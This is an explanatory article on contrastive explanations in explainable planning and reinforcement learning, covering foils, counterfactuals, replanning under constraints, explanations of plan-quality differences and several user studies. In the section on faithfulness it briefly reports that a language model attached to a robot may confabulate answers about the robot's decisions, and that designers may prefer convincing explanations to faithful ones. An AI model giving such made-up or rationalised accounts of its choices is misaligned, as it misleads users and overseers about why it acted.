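# Why did the agent do A rather than B? Answers from explainable planning and explainable reinforcement learning

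## What does "why A rather than B?" ask, and what kinds of agent must answer it?

Explainable planning and explainable reinforcement learning are branches of artificial intelligence research that try to make an automated agent's choices understandable to people. An agent here is any system that picks actions one after another, such as a program that schedules trucks, a household robot or a game player. Explainable planning deals with agents that search an explicit description of their task for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Explainable reinforcement learning deals with agents that have learned what to do by trial and error, from rewards. Both fields are fairly young. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) set out an early roadmap for explaining planners, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers.

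People can ask "why did the agent do that?" in the same words but need different answers, depending on what they expected instead. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by the road or by the bridge, and it takes the road. If the person asking expected it to use the bridge, a good answer mentions a difference between the two routes, such as a risk of damage on the bridge. If they expected the robot to wait until the afternoon, the answer should mention the delivery deadline rather than the state of the bridge. If they expected a different robot to make the trip, the answer may be that only this one had a charged battery.

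"Why A rather than B?" is a contrastive question. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened (A) the fact and the alternative the questioner has in mind (B) the foil. Miller (2017) adopted both terms in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, and most researchers on explainable agents now use them.

### Why the foil matters

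Miller's argument that why-questions are contrastive starts from the observation that people mostly ask them about things that surprised them. Surprise implies that they expected something else, and that expectation is the foil, whether or not they state it. For "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil might be leaving it closed, opening the window, or Michael opening it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

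Lipton turned this into a rule, the Difference Condition. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. The customer's order explains why the robot set out, but it doesn't explain the choice of road, because the robot would have had the same order if it had taken the bridge.

The rule also makes contrastive questions easier to answer. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Having six legs is enough to explain why the program chose "beetle" rather than "spider", even though bees and flies also have six. Without a foil, the program would have to list everything that makes a beetle a beetle.

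Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every why-question has a foil, and hold that some are about a plain fact. A curious person with no prior expectation may want the unbroken chain of causes that led to an event. This seems right for a visitor seeing a delivery robot for the first time, but it barely weakens the contrastive view of the cases at issue here, where someone expected B and got A.

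These questions are hard to answer in practice because people leave the foil out. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that's where the money is. He had answered "why banks rather than other things?" when his questioner presumably meant "why rob at all?" Even a stated foil can include many alternatives. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) points out that the foil of "why is this action not in the plan?" is every plan that contains the action.

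Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, give a case where this goes wrong. A program plans to deliver two packages with two trucks. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so they ask why the first package does not go into the other truck. The program makes a new plan with that change but swaps the packages, so both trucks still go out. The user meant "put it in the truck that already holds the other package", but the question specified only which truck the first package should go into.

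The questions so far are local: each is about one decision. A global question is about how the agent decides in general, such as how the robot picks routes. Saulières divides explanations of trained agents into three kinds, which explain a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the agent's overall behaviour. "Why A rather than B?" is normally local, though a person may ask it many times to build up a global picture.

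### Changing the action or changing the situation

Even with the foil settled, an answer can compare two quite different things.

One comparison keeps the situation and changes the action. For example, we can ask what would have happened if the robot had taken the bridge at the same fork, in the same weather and with the same parcel. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, make this comparison for a simulated driver on a motorway. They force the agent to take its second-best action, let it carry on as usual for a few steps, and show the result beside what it actually did. They say this answers "what if?" and accept that viewers must infer the "why" themselves.

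The other comparison keeps the agent the same and changes the situation, to find what would have to be different for the robot to choose the bridge. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to programs that classify things. For example, someone whose loan application fails wants to know which details to change so that the next one succeeds. For a game-playing agent, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a counterfactual state as the current situation changed as little as possible so that the agent picks the other action.

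These are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call both "counterfactual". *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts its own search for alternative actions with better outcomes with Gajcin and Dusparic's altered situations. It also notes another of their variants, which changes the agent's goal. For example, would the robot have crossed the bridge if it had given more weight to speed?

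A hypothetical fault in the robot shows how the two answers can differ. Suppose the bridge is open and quicker, but a striped barrier stands beside it, and the robot's neural network steers it away from striped barriers. Changing the action shows that the robot would have arrived sooner by the bridge, so the choice was poor, but it doesn't explain why the robot made that choice. Changing the situation shows that the robot would have crossed if the barrier had not been there. This identifies the trigger but leaves open whether avoiding the bridge was sensible. Working out what would have followed from B also requires some way of predicting the world, such as a model or a simulator, whereas finding out when the agent would have chosen B requires only the agent and altered situations to test it in.

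### Merit, process and training

The answer may concern the merits of A compared with B, the calculation that selected A, or, for an agent that learns, the training that produced the preference. In the barrier example, the merit answer is that the road was the worse route. The process answer is that the barrier in the camera image pushed the network's output towards the road. The training answer might be that in every practice run a striped barrier meant a closed bridge. All three can be true together, and someone who wants to repair the robot needs the last two much more than the first.

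Much of explainable planning is about the merit of the plan. Fox and colleagues suggest that it is usually enough to show that the plan is no worse than one containing the questioner's alternative. Krarup and colleagues answer by planning again with that alternative built in. They say that because their method works with any planner, it cannot address questions about the planning process. Miller would call such an answer a justification, which explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

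An explanation is faithful when it states what produced the choice rather than just a plausible reason for it. A merit answer can be true and still be unfaithful if presented as the cause. "The road was safer" describes the robot's reasoning only if safety was part of it. If a program compared the costs of both routes and took the lower-cost one, merit and process nearly coincide, and citing the costs is faithful. Citing costs would be a rationalisation if the choice came from a neural network that never represented cost.

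The risk is greatest with post hoc explanations, which are computed after training for agents that weren't designed to be interpretable. Gajcin and Dusparic contrast these with intrinsic explanations, where the agent's own structure is readable, as in a small decision tree. The tree is both the explanation and the mechanism that chooses the action. A post hoc explanation is separate from the agent's mechanism and may not match it.

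Miller also observes that a designer who wants people to trust a system might prefer a convincing explanation to a faithful one, while the person who asked only wants to understand. Fluent text is now very easy to produce, and Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a language model attached to a robot may confabulate answers if it has no access to the robot's logs and decision-making.

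An answer must be useful as well as faithful, and having one quality is little evidence of the other. Many planners choose actions using a rough numerical estimate of the distance left to the goal, and Fox and colleagues think that telling an ordinary user those estimates explains nothing. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that explanations of the algorithm help the people who develop and debug it, while end users are generally better served by explanations based on the description of the task.

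### What people ask

Fox and colleagues listed six questions that a planning system should be able to answer and described what would count as an answer to each.

1. Why did you do that? In a long plan the answer may be a later action that this one makes possible. They cite a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, because by the evening peak, when the change was needed, demand would have left no room to make it. In a short plan the question more likely hides a foil: "I would have done B."
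2. Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done? The answer shows a flaw in the alternative, or shows that it is no better.
3. Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? Here the questioner has named the measure. If the planner was working to a different measure, saying so is a valid answer.
4. Why can't you do that? The planner has found no plan, and the answer has to establish that none exists. Turning an exhaustive search into a short argument is very hard.
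5. Why do I need to replan now? The answer names the thing that the plan was relying on and that has turned out false.
6. Why do I not need to replan? Something looks wrong to the observer, and the answer shows either that it does no harm or that it was to be expected.

The list came from the researchers' own reflection, whereas Krarup and colleagues collected questions from 15 people with no background in planning. They showed the participants animations of three plans: a family of five crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants had a detailed description of each scenario and rewatched each animation until they ran out of questions. Of the 168 questions they produced, 157 were why-questions, 6 asked "what" and 5 asked "how". Krarup and colleagues then sorted the questions by the contrast each one implied.

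| Form of the question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than absent? | 75 |
| Why is A used in this state, rather than action B? | 35 |
| Why is A absent from the plan, rather than in it? | 17 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Why is A used outside a certain time window, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why is A used at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
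| Why is A not used within a certain time window? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

The predominance of "why" looks solid for this setting. For the second and third animations the researchers told people to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which must have encouraged why-questions. But they gave no such instruction for the first, and there 65 of 67 questions were why-questions anyway. (Their significance test treats the 168 questions as independent, although only 15 people wrote them.)

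The claim that about 90% of the questions were contrastive is less well supported, because the researchers supplied a foil when a participant gave none. They counted "why did it do A?" as "why A rather than not A?" Only the 35 questions in the second row contrasted one named action with another. The study therefore gives good evidence that people ask for reasons when they look at plans, but weaker evidence that they usually have a definite alternative in mind.

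Wachowiak and colleagues got a very different result when they showed 100 people short videos of household robots, or brief written reports of a robot's day, and gathered 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and only 28% of those stated a contrast. People asked more often for details of what the robot had done (21.4%) and about what else it could do (12.6%). Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each type of question. Why-questions ranked second from last at 3.58, and questions about how the robot would cope with potential problems ranked first at 4.01.

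The most likely reason for the gap is how much each audience already knew. Krarup's participants had the task explained to them and could watch every step, so they mainly lacked reasons. Wachowiak's participants saw either clips averaging 35 seconds or a terse list of chores. In Wachowiak's data, questions about what had happened made up 36% of the total after a written report and 16% after a video, which fits this explanation because a video shows more. Krarup and colleagues also mention a study of people assessing an agent in the strategy game StarCraft, where much is hidden from view. Over 70% of the questions in that study were "what" questions. They also describe an automated drilling project in which users first asked global questions to check that the system's description of the job was right, then asked about the reasons for specific actions once they trusted it.

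"Why A rather than B?" is thus a question for people who already know what the agent did and have some idea of what else it could have done. This group is narrower than early work assumed, though it includes the operators and experts who must approve a plan or find a fault. The top-rated category in the household study also contains many questions like "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" These are about what the same agent would do in another situation, which is close to the second of the two comparisons above.

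### What the agent has to work with

How well any of these questions can fare depends on what is inside the agent.

A planner is a program that works from a planning model, an explicit description of the starting state, the goal, and each available action with its conditions, effects and cost. For the robot, driving over the bridge might require the bridge to be open and put the robot on the far bank, with the time taken as its cost. The planner searches this model for a plan, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, typically guided by rough estimates (heuristics) of which directions are promising. By convention the model holds "axioms, not advice", a phrase from the planning researcher Drew McDermott that Fox and colleagues quote. This means that the model describes what the robot can do, and the planner chooses among the options. Anyone can therefore test the foil against the same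 model. With realistic timing and quantities, though, planners often cannot guarantee the best plan, so part of the answer to "why the road?" may be that the search found the road first.

Other agents run on goals and rules that a programmer wrote, such as "if the bridge is wet and the parcel is fragile, take the road". Their reasons are already written in roughly the form that people use to give reasons.

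Reinforcement learning usually describes the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives its action in every state. Some policies give only the probability of each action, so chance is part of the explanation for any single choice.

Many such agents score their actions. The score is the Q-value, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes an action now and follows its policy afterwards:

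$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy, and $R_1, R_2, R_3$ the rewards in the order they arrive. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance outcomes, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent starts with arbitrary scores. After each step, it updates the score of the action it just took, moving it part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted best score available in the next state. If the robot always takes the action with the highest score, "the road scored higher than the bridge" is a faithful answer, but it explains little because the score combines delay, damage and everything else into a single total.

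An agent with look-ahead search does some of its computation when it chooses an action. It uses a model or simulator to try out actions and follow their consequences for several steps, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks the action that scores best. A planner also searches, but usually for a complete plan to reach a goal, whereas this kind of agent often looks only a limited number of steps ahead and searches again after each move.

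Finally, a policy may consist only of a neural network. The network takes in camera images or sensor readings and applies layers of arithmetic, using a large set of learned numbers (weights), to produce an action or a probability for each action. It may contain no stated goal or forecast that a person could read. These categories overlap, since a network can also compute Q-values or guide a search.

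These agents do not normally keep a record of their training, so explaining where a preference came from depends on what the developers saved. The table lists what is available when the agent chooses.

| Kind of agent | What it holds that an answer could draw on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a planning model | Starting state, goal, every action's conditions, effects and cost; the finished plan | A plan that contains the foil, until someone runs the planner again |
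| Agent with goals and rules | Its goals, its current information, the rules that applied | How much better A was than B, unless the programmer gave the options numbers |
| Agent that scores its actions | A Q-value for A and for B in the present state | What the total consists of, and the events it predicts |
| Agent with look-ahead search | The futures it tried after A and after B, with an estimate for each | Futures the search skipped |
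| Neural network alone | Weights, internal activity, a preferred action or a probability for each action | A readable goal, forecast or comparison |

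## How does a planner answer by working out the alternative?

A planner usually stops with one finished plan. If that plan takes the road, it contains nothing about what the bridge would have cost. The obvious remedy is to run the planner again and make it use the bridge. Krarup and colleagues worked this idea out in detail, in five steps:

1. Turn the question into a constraint. "Why doesn't the robot use the bridge?" becomes "the plan must include crossing the bridge".
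2. Write the constraint into the planning model. The result is a hypothetical model.
3. Run the same planner on the hypothetical model to get a hypothetical plan.
4. Check that the hypothetical plan also works in the original model.
5. Show the two plans side by side, with their costs.

The person can then ask another question about either plan, and the process starts again.

Suppose the delivery robot takes 9 minutes by road and 4 by the bridge, but the bridge can bear only a light robot, and unloading the robot's other cargo takes 7 minutes. The original plan takes the road. When the constraint forces the plan to use the bridge, the planner adds the unloading without being told to, because crossing has "the robot is light" as a condition. The hypothetical plan takes 7 + 4 = 11 minutes, so the answer is that the bridge would have been 2 minutes slower. This gives someone who had compared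 only 4 minutes with 9 a reason to accept the road.

The planning model is written $\Pi$, the constraint $\phi$, and the hypothetical model $\Pi \times \phi$. By definition, every plan for $\Pi \times \phi$ is also a plan for $\Pi$ and satisfies $\phi$, so the constraint can remove options but never add any. This keeps the comparison fair, since the robot could have carried out either plan.

Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, proposed running these steps in a separate program that wraps around whatever planner an organisation already uses. Their main argument is that the people who authorise an expensive or dangerous plan, for example in oil drilling, would not trust an explanation from a planner or a model other than their own. Step 4 is needed for the same reason, because the new plan comes from a hypothetical model and has to be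 checked against the trusted one. The wrapper needs access to the planning model but not to the planner's code.

### Forcing an action into the plan

Planners generally have no setting for "include this action", so Krarup and colleagues express the demand as part of the goal. They use PDDL, a standard language for planning models, in which the goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. To force in an action $a$, they invent a fact, "has done $a$", which is false at the start. They add it to the effects of $a$ and to the goal $G$:

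$$\text{Eff}'(a) = \text{Eff}(a) \cup \{\text{has\_done\_}a\}, \qquad G' = G \cup \{\text{has\_done\_}a\}$$

A planner can be made to include an action $a$ by adding the fact "done $a$" to the goal. Only $a$ makes this fact true, so every plan that reaches the new goal contains $a$. To forbid $a$, we instead add the fact "not done $a$" to the goal. This fact starts out true, and performing $a$ deletes it.

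Their worked example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 must go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet down there, and it can't do this while carrying a pallet. The robots can't be at the same shelf at the same time. Jerry starts at shelf 3 and Tom at shelf 5.

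In the original plan Tom only prepares the way. Tom sets up shelf 6, then shelf 1, and drives on to shelf 2 so as not to block Jerry, who carries both pallets. The cost of the plan is its duration, 20.003 minutes. (The thousandths are tiny gaps that the planner leaves between actions.)

This looks odd because Tom is next to pallet 2 after 3 minutes but drives off without it. A user might well ask why Tom doesn't load it. If the planner is forced to include that action, Tom sets up both shelves, then comes back for pallet 2 and delivers it, while Jerry waits for shelf 6 to become free. This hypothetical plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer than the original.

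Krarup and colleagues wrote similar constructions for the other types of question from their first user study. For questions about timing, for example, they add a fact that is true only during the permitted period and make it a condition of the action. The table shows the results for the same warehouse plan.

| Question about the original plan | What happens in the hypothetical plan | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
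| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2 at shelf 6? | Tom delivers pallet 2 | 23.502 |
| Why does Tom drive on from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | Tom delivers pallet 2 | 23.502 |
| Why does Jerry unload pallet 2 outside minutes 11 to 13? | Tom delivers pallet 2 | 23.502 |
| Why does Jerry unload pallet 1 before pallet 2, rather than after? | Tom delivers pallet 1, Jerry pallet 2 | 27.503 |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 1 at minute 8, rather than at least 8 minutes later? | Jerry delivers both, after waiting for Tom | 27.501 |

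The first three questions produce the same plan. For the third, this is probably not what the user wanted. The constraint stopped Jerry from unloading pallet 2 outside minutes 11 to 13, and the planner satisfied it by giving the job to Tom. If the user insists that Jerry unload it in that window, no plan exists. The fourth answer has the same flaw. Jerry never unloads pallet 1, so the required order holds trivially. The user can fix either question by adding another constraint, but has to notice the problem first.

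### Replacing A by B at a given moment

Forcing B in leaves the planner free to put it anywhere in the plan. Often the user means something narrower, namely what would have happened if the agent had done B at the moment when it did A. For this, Krarup and colleagues keep the original plan up to A and replan only what follows. If the original plan is $\langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ and A is the action $a_i$, the hypothetical plan is

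$$\langle a_1, \dots, a_{i-1},\ B,\ a'_1, \dots, a'_m \rangle$$

The program computes the state after $a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}$ and B, and makes it the new starting state. Some earlier actions may still be under way, so the program schedules their remaining effects. The planner then finds the actions $a'_1, \dots, a'_m$ that lead from this state to the original goal.

A user might ask, "Why does Tom set up shelf 6, rather than load pallet 2?" In the original plan, Tom starts setting up the shelf at 3.001. In the alternative, Tom starts loading the pallet at that time and finishes at 5.001. Jerry set off on a five-minute drive to shelf 4 at 2.000, so the new starting state includes Jerry's arrival, due in 1.999 minutes. The task is impossible from this state because both robots are carrying pallets, no shelf is ready to receive one, and a robot carrying a pallet can't set up a shelf.

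Cashmore and colleagues asked almost the same question one action later, when Tom has finished with shelf 6 and is about to leave for shelf 1. The request was impossible a minute earlier, but now the planner finds a plan that takes 23.504 minutes. In it, Tom pointlessly picks up pallet 2, immediately puts it back on shelf 6, and carries on as before.

The imagined user then objects that Tom should have taken the pallet to its destination. Forcing Tom to unload it at shelf 1 gives a plan of 21.505 minutes. The same route takes 23.502 minutes in the later paper because Tom finishes the one-minute job at each shelf before driving away, whereas in the 2019 plan Tom leaves just after starting it. The user's idea therefore looks either 1.5 or 3.5 minutes worse, depending on a timing detail that few users would think to check.

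The replacement method can't start for the delivery robot, because the robot still has its cargo at the fork and crossing the bridge is not an available action. XAI-PLAN, the earlier program by Borgo and colleagues, lists only actions whose conditions already hold at the chosen moment, so it would leave out the bridge. To learn about the 11 minutes, the user has to ask for a plan that crosses the bridge at some point.

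Keeping the first part of the plan can also make B look worse than it is. In one of Borgo and colleagues' examples, two drivers are due to take two trucks, and one driver has a long walk to reach them. The user asks for both packages to go in one truck. The replacement takes effect only after the long walk, even though the other driver could have made both deliveries alone. Borgo and colleagues avoid this by planning the ending first, starting from the user's action, and then planning a new beginning that achieves only what the user's action and the ending require. This removes the walk, but the new beginning may never pass through the situation the user was asking about.

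### When the forced action does nothing useful

When a planner includes an action only to satisfy a constraint, nothing requires the plan to make good use of that action, as when Tom picks up a pallet and puts it straight back.

Krarup and colleagues give the example question "Why doesn't Tom set up shelf 4?" Neither pallet needs to go to shelf 4. In the hypothetical plan, Tom makes a detour there, sets up the shelf, drives back and then does everything as before. The whole plan takes 23.004 minutes, and it would still be valid if the set-up action were deleted. The user learns how much time the detour adds, but not whether having shelf 4 ready could have been useful.

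To demand a useful role, they track everything that depends on the forced action. The action now produces a marked copy of each fact it makes true. Every other action gets extra versions that require a marked fact and pass the mark on to their own effects. At least one part of the goal has to end up with a mark. If $g_i$ are the parts of the goal and $g'_i$ their marked copies, the new goal is

$$G \land \bigvee_i \,(g_i \land g'_i)$$

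With this requirement, the plan's duration rises to 29.003 minutes. Tom now carries pallet 1 to shelf 4, puts it down, picks it up again and takes it to shelf 6. Setting up shelf 4 is now necessary, but only in the narrow sense that it can't be deleted on its own. The plan still works if you delete the setting up, the putting down and the picking up together, as Krarup and colleagues point out. Ruling out such redundant groups of actions would probably take a long series of further searches, which they leave for future work.

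The figure of 29.003 also overstates how much time it adds to give the action a role. The model allows a plan of about 24.5 minutes that meets the same requirement, but the planner didn't find it. In that plan, Tom sets up the shelves exactly as in the 23.004-minute plan. Jerry has two minutes to spare before shelf 6 is free, and puts pallet 1 down at shelf 4 on the way and picks it up again. A user who saw only the 29.003 figure would conclude that shelf 4 was a much worse choice than it is.

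### How long do the answers take?

An extra constraint could make a planning problem much harder, so answers might take too long to be useful. Krarup and colleagues tested this with a planner called POPF on standard competition problems. They used four problems from each of three domains: scheduling astronauts' work on a space station, moving and stacking crates, and running lifts in a building. For every problem they generated ten random questions of each of seven types, 840 in all. They gave POPF 3 minutes per question, or 6 for questions about one hard crate problem.

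Most answers took about as long to compute as the original plan. For each of the 12 problems, the median planning time either rose by less than 4 seconds or fell. Individual questions varied far more. On the hard crate problem, one constraint added 117 seconds and a second cut 245 seconds, presumably because the second constraint ruled out an unpromising part of the search.

These medians cover only the questions that POPF answered. It found no plan in time for 86 of the 840, and the researchers had already replaced any question that was provably impossible. The method was least dependable for questions that removed an action, which failed in 30 of 120 cases, including all 20 on the two smallest space-station problems. Those plans are short, and some of their actions may be indispensable, but POPF couldn't establish that. Removing an action is how the method answers "Why is this action in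 the plan?", which was by far the most common type of question in the researchers' own user study.

A second experiment tested questions asked one after another. Starting from 30 problems, with a flight-planning domain in place of the crates, the researchers added up to 12 constraints one at a time, each prompted by the latest plan, and allowed 5 minutes per run. They left out replacement questions, which make the problem smaller by fixing part of the plan. POPF handled all 12 constraints in 20 of the 30 problems. In three, it failed before reaching five constraints, roughly the number of questions people asked when they later used the system.

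As constraints were added, planning time tended to jump at one particular constraint rather than climb steadily, and a later constraint sometimes made the problem easier again. By the last round, planning took less than 30 seconds longer than at the start for most of the space-station and flight problems, and 50 to 100 seconds longer for most of the lift problems. Statistical tests found a significant slowdown in only 4 of the 30 problems, but each series had at most 12 steps, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate one. The results support the claim that a conversation of several questions is usually practical, though the user may have to wait for answers on large problems.

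### What does the comparison prove?

A comparison is more conclusive when the hypothetical plan turns out better than the original. If that plan also passes the check against the original model, it proves that the original plan was not the best one. If the hypothetical plan is worse, we can conclude that B is worse only by assuming that the planner found the best plan containing B, and planners that handle durations and quantities can rarely guarantee this. Suppose that the delivery robot could also have left its cargo in a locker by the bridge in 3 minutes, but the search missed this option. The best plan using the bridge would take 7 minutes, but the user would still be told that it takes 11.

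The computational tests show that such misses are common. On the harder problems, many random constraints led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement cut a plan's duration of 256 by about 85, or a third, although the question behind it was not aimed at a weakness in the plan. Krarup and colleagues reasonably count this as a benefit, since a user's question can lead to a better plan, and they say the system should then acknowledge that the user's version is better. But the same weakness in the planner can also make a good suggestion look bad, with no warning to the user.

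Getting no plan at all is even weaker evidence. B may be impossible, or the planner may have run out of time, and the program's output doesn't show which.

The hypothetical plan did not exist when the planner chose the road, so the answer "the bridge would cost 11 and the road costs 9" is faithful to the reason for that choice only if the planner guarantees the lowest-cost plan. The user sees the same display either way, so a faithful answer would also have to include the kind of planner used.

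Finally, the user has to put the question in the planner's vocabulary. The user's model and the planner's may differ on how long an action takes or what it requires, but they need the same names for actions and objects. The question "Why did pallet 1 take so long?", for example, includes no action that the program could force or forbid. Krarup and colleagues suggest approaching such questions through a series of constraints that push the relevant actions closer together in time. This always works in principle, because enough constraints can single out any valid plan, but the user has to know which constraints to ask for.

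Questions about purpose are harder. To answer "Why use A rather than B to achieve P?", the planner has to avoid using A to achieve P. Banning A everywhere is too strict, since the plan may need it for something else. Cashmore and colleagues note that planning languages have no good way to express a ban on using A for only one purpose.

### Extensions

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies the same approach to systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a car whose speed varies smoothly between control actions. Sarwar's tool addresses two of the weaknesses above. It rebuilds the model and replans repeatedly, rather than accepting the first hypothetical plan, and uses bisection to search for a better plan by a measure such as duration or number of actions. It also works with two different planners, so a user can see whether a poor result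 for B comes from B itself or from the planner.

The other weakness is that a planner's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. For hybrid systems, no method can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Sarwar therefore uses bounded reachability analysis, which can prove that no plan exists within a set limit. This gives the user a firmer answer than a planner that has run out of time, though a plan may still exist beyond the limit.

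Other researchers have worked on the last of the five steps. When users see two lists of actions with the differences in colour, they still have to work out what matters, and in the warehouse the same list had to serve as the answer to three different questions. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2026) turn the comparison into a narrative in *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans*. Their algorithm finds the knowledge on which two robot plans differ and builds the narrative around it. In their evaluation, its explanations were better than a baseline algorithm's.

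## What makes the alternative worse, or impossible?

"The bridge would have taken two minutes longer" states the difference between two plans but doesn't explain why the bridge is slower, which the person may still want to know. In the study by Krarup and colleagues, users who saw plans side by side wanted deeper explanations of the differences. "Because you insisted on the bridge" would be true but unhelpful, so the explanation has to name another cause in the task, such as the weight limit or the time it takes to unload.

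### Loosening the task until the difference disappears

In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) look for causes by experimenting on the planning model. They loosen one part of the task, both in the original problem and in the version that includes the foil, and solve both again. If the two new plans have equal cost, the loosened part is a cause of the original difference in cost. They call a loosened problem an abstraction, meaning that every plan that solved the problem before still solves it, and other plans may too. Loosening can therefore lower the cost of the best plan but never raise it.

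In their main example, one driver has to deliver meat and cereals to different places, using either an ordinary truck or a refrigerated one. Delivering the cereals first takes 25 minutes, and delivering the meat first takes 35. Unrefrigerated meat spoils after 22 minutes, so only the refrigerated truck can take the shorter route. A user who insists on the ordinary truck gets a plan that is 10 minutes longer. If the program removes the spoilage rule, the ordinary truck can also finish in 25 minutes, so that rule is a cause of the extra 10 minutes.

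The program can loosen a model in four ways. It can delete a fact everywhere (such as whether a truck is refrigerated), delete a condition of an action (such as that food must be fresh on delivery), let an action take any length of time, or let a scheduled event happen at any time. Often several of these changes would close the gap, so the program needs a way to choose between them. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. Let $\pi$ be the original plan, $\pi^c$ the plan with the foil, and $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi^c_\alpha$ the corresponding plans after loosening part $\alpha$ of the model. $M$ is a plan's cost, and $D$ is the absolute difference in cost between two plans.

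$$\text{convergence} = 1 - \frac{D(\pi_\alpha, \pi^c_\alpha)}{D(\pi, \pi^c)}, \qquad \text{perturbation} = \frac{D(\pi, \pi_\alpha)}{M(\pi)}$$

Convergence is the share of the gap that the loosening removes. Perturbation is how much the loosening changes the cost of the original plan, as a fraction of that cost. For the delivery robot, the road takes 9 minutes, while the bridge takes 11, including 7 for unloading.

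| Change to the task | Best plan | Best plan using the bridge | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 11 | | |
| No weight limit | 4 | 4 | 1 − 0/2 = 1 | 5/9 |
| Unloading can take as little as 5 minutes | 9 | 9 | 1 − 0/2 = 1 | 0 |
| Unloading can take as little as 6 minutes | 9 | 10 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 |

The changes in the second and third rows both remove the whole difference, but the third is the cleaner cause. Without the weight limit, the robot would cross the bridge anyway, so it would no longer choose the road plan that the person asked about. With faster unloading, the road is still as good as any other route, and the bridge becomes equally good. Krarup and colleagues prefer explanations that alter the original model as little as possible (low perturbation), because they consider that model the best available description of the world.

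Many people would still name the weight limit, and the measure seems to penalize it too heavily. To score 1 for convergence and 0 for perturbation, a loosening must make the bridge exactly as good as the road. An obstacle whose removal would make the bridge better than the road scores worse, however important it is. Exact ties arise naturally in the truck example because both trucks can drive the same route. When A and B are different routes, someone has to adjust a number until they tie, and the 2024 program can't do this. The program would let unloading take any length of time, including almost none, which cuts the bridge time to about 4 minutes and brings the perturbation back to about 5/9.

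A good score doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation either. In the truck example, the program tested 585 combinations of loosenings, of which 489 brought the two times within two minutes of each other. The program rated 8 as optimal. The first of those 8 deleted the fact that records which truck a package is in, so the refrigerated truck could keep the meat cold from the depot even while the ordinary truck was delivering it.

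The method is also slow, because each candidate has to go through the planner twice. The truck example took 20 seconds, but a planetary rover problem that needed two conditions removed together took nearly three hours. In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of candidates, for example by never adding to a set of loosenings that already works. They also started with the loosenings that left the original plan's actions most intact. This cut the average time to the first full explanation from 323 seconds to 218, which is still long for a conversation.

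### Do people explain differences this way?

For their study of human explanations, Krarup and colleagues recruited 20 people online and gave each of them four planning tasks with two foils per task. The participants saw the best plan and, if one existed, the worse plan that the foil led to. They then wrote why the foil made things worse, giving 160 explanations in total.

The researchers classed 123 of these explanations as causal. The other 37 only described a difference, as in "Because more steps are involved as two instruments are being used." They matched 151 explanations, or 94%, to at least one abstraction. Of the 265 abstractions they extracted, 60% removed the difference completely, and about four fifths of those also left the original plan's cost unchanged.

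The 94% is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any sensible comment on a plan would count as an abstraction. The researchers counted one whenever someone blamed a condition or a duration, even in a purely descriptive answer. For example, they treated a remark that an extra journey adds five minutes as loosening the driving time.

The 60% figure is more informative because an answer could fail that test. Indeed, 48 of the abstractions had no effect on the difference. More than half of these came from one question about a satellite. People blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite can do this while doing other things, so it adds no time. An automatic method could correct this kind of mistake.

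Some of the scoring is puzzling, though. For the question about the unrefrigerated truck, the most common reason was the longer travel time. The researchers scored this as a complete cause with no perturbation, yet they give "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" as an example of a mere description. Also, if driving could take any length of time, the original plan would get shorter too, so the perturbation shouldn't be zero.

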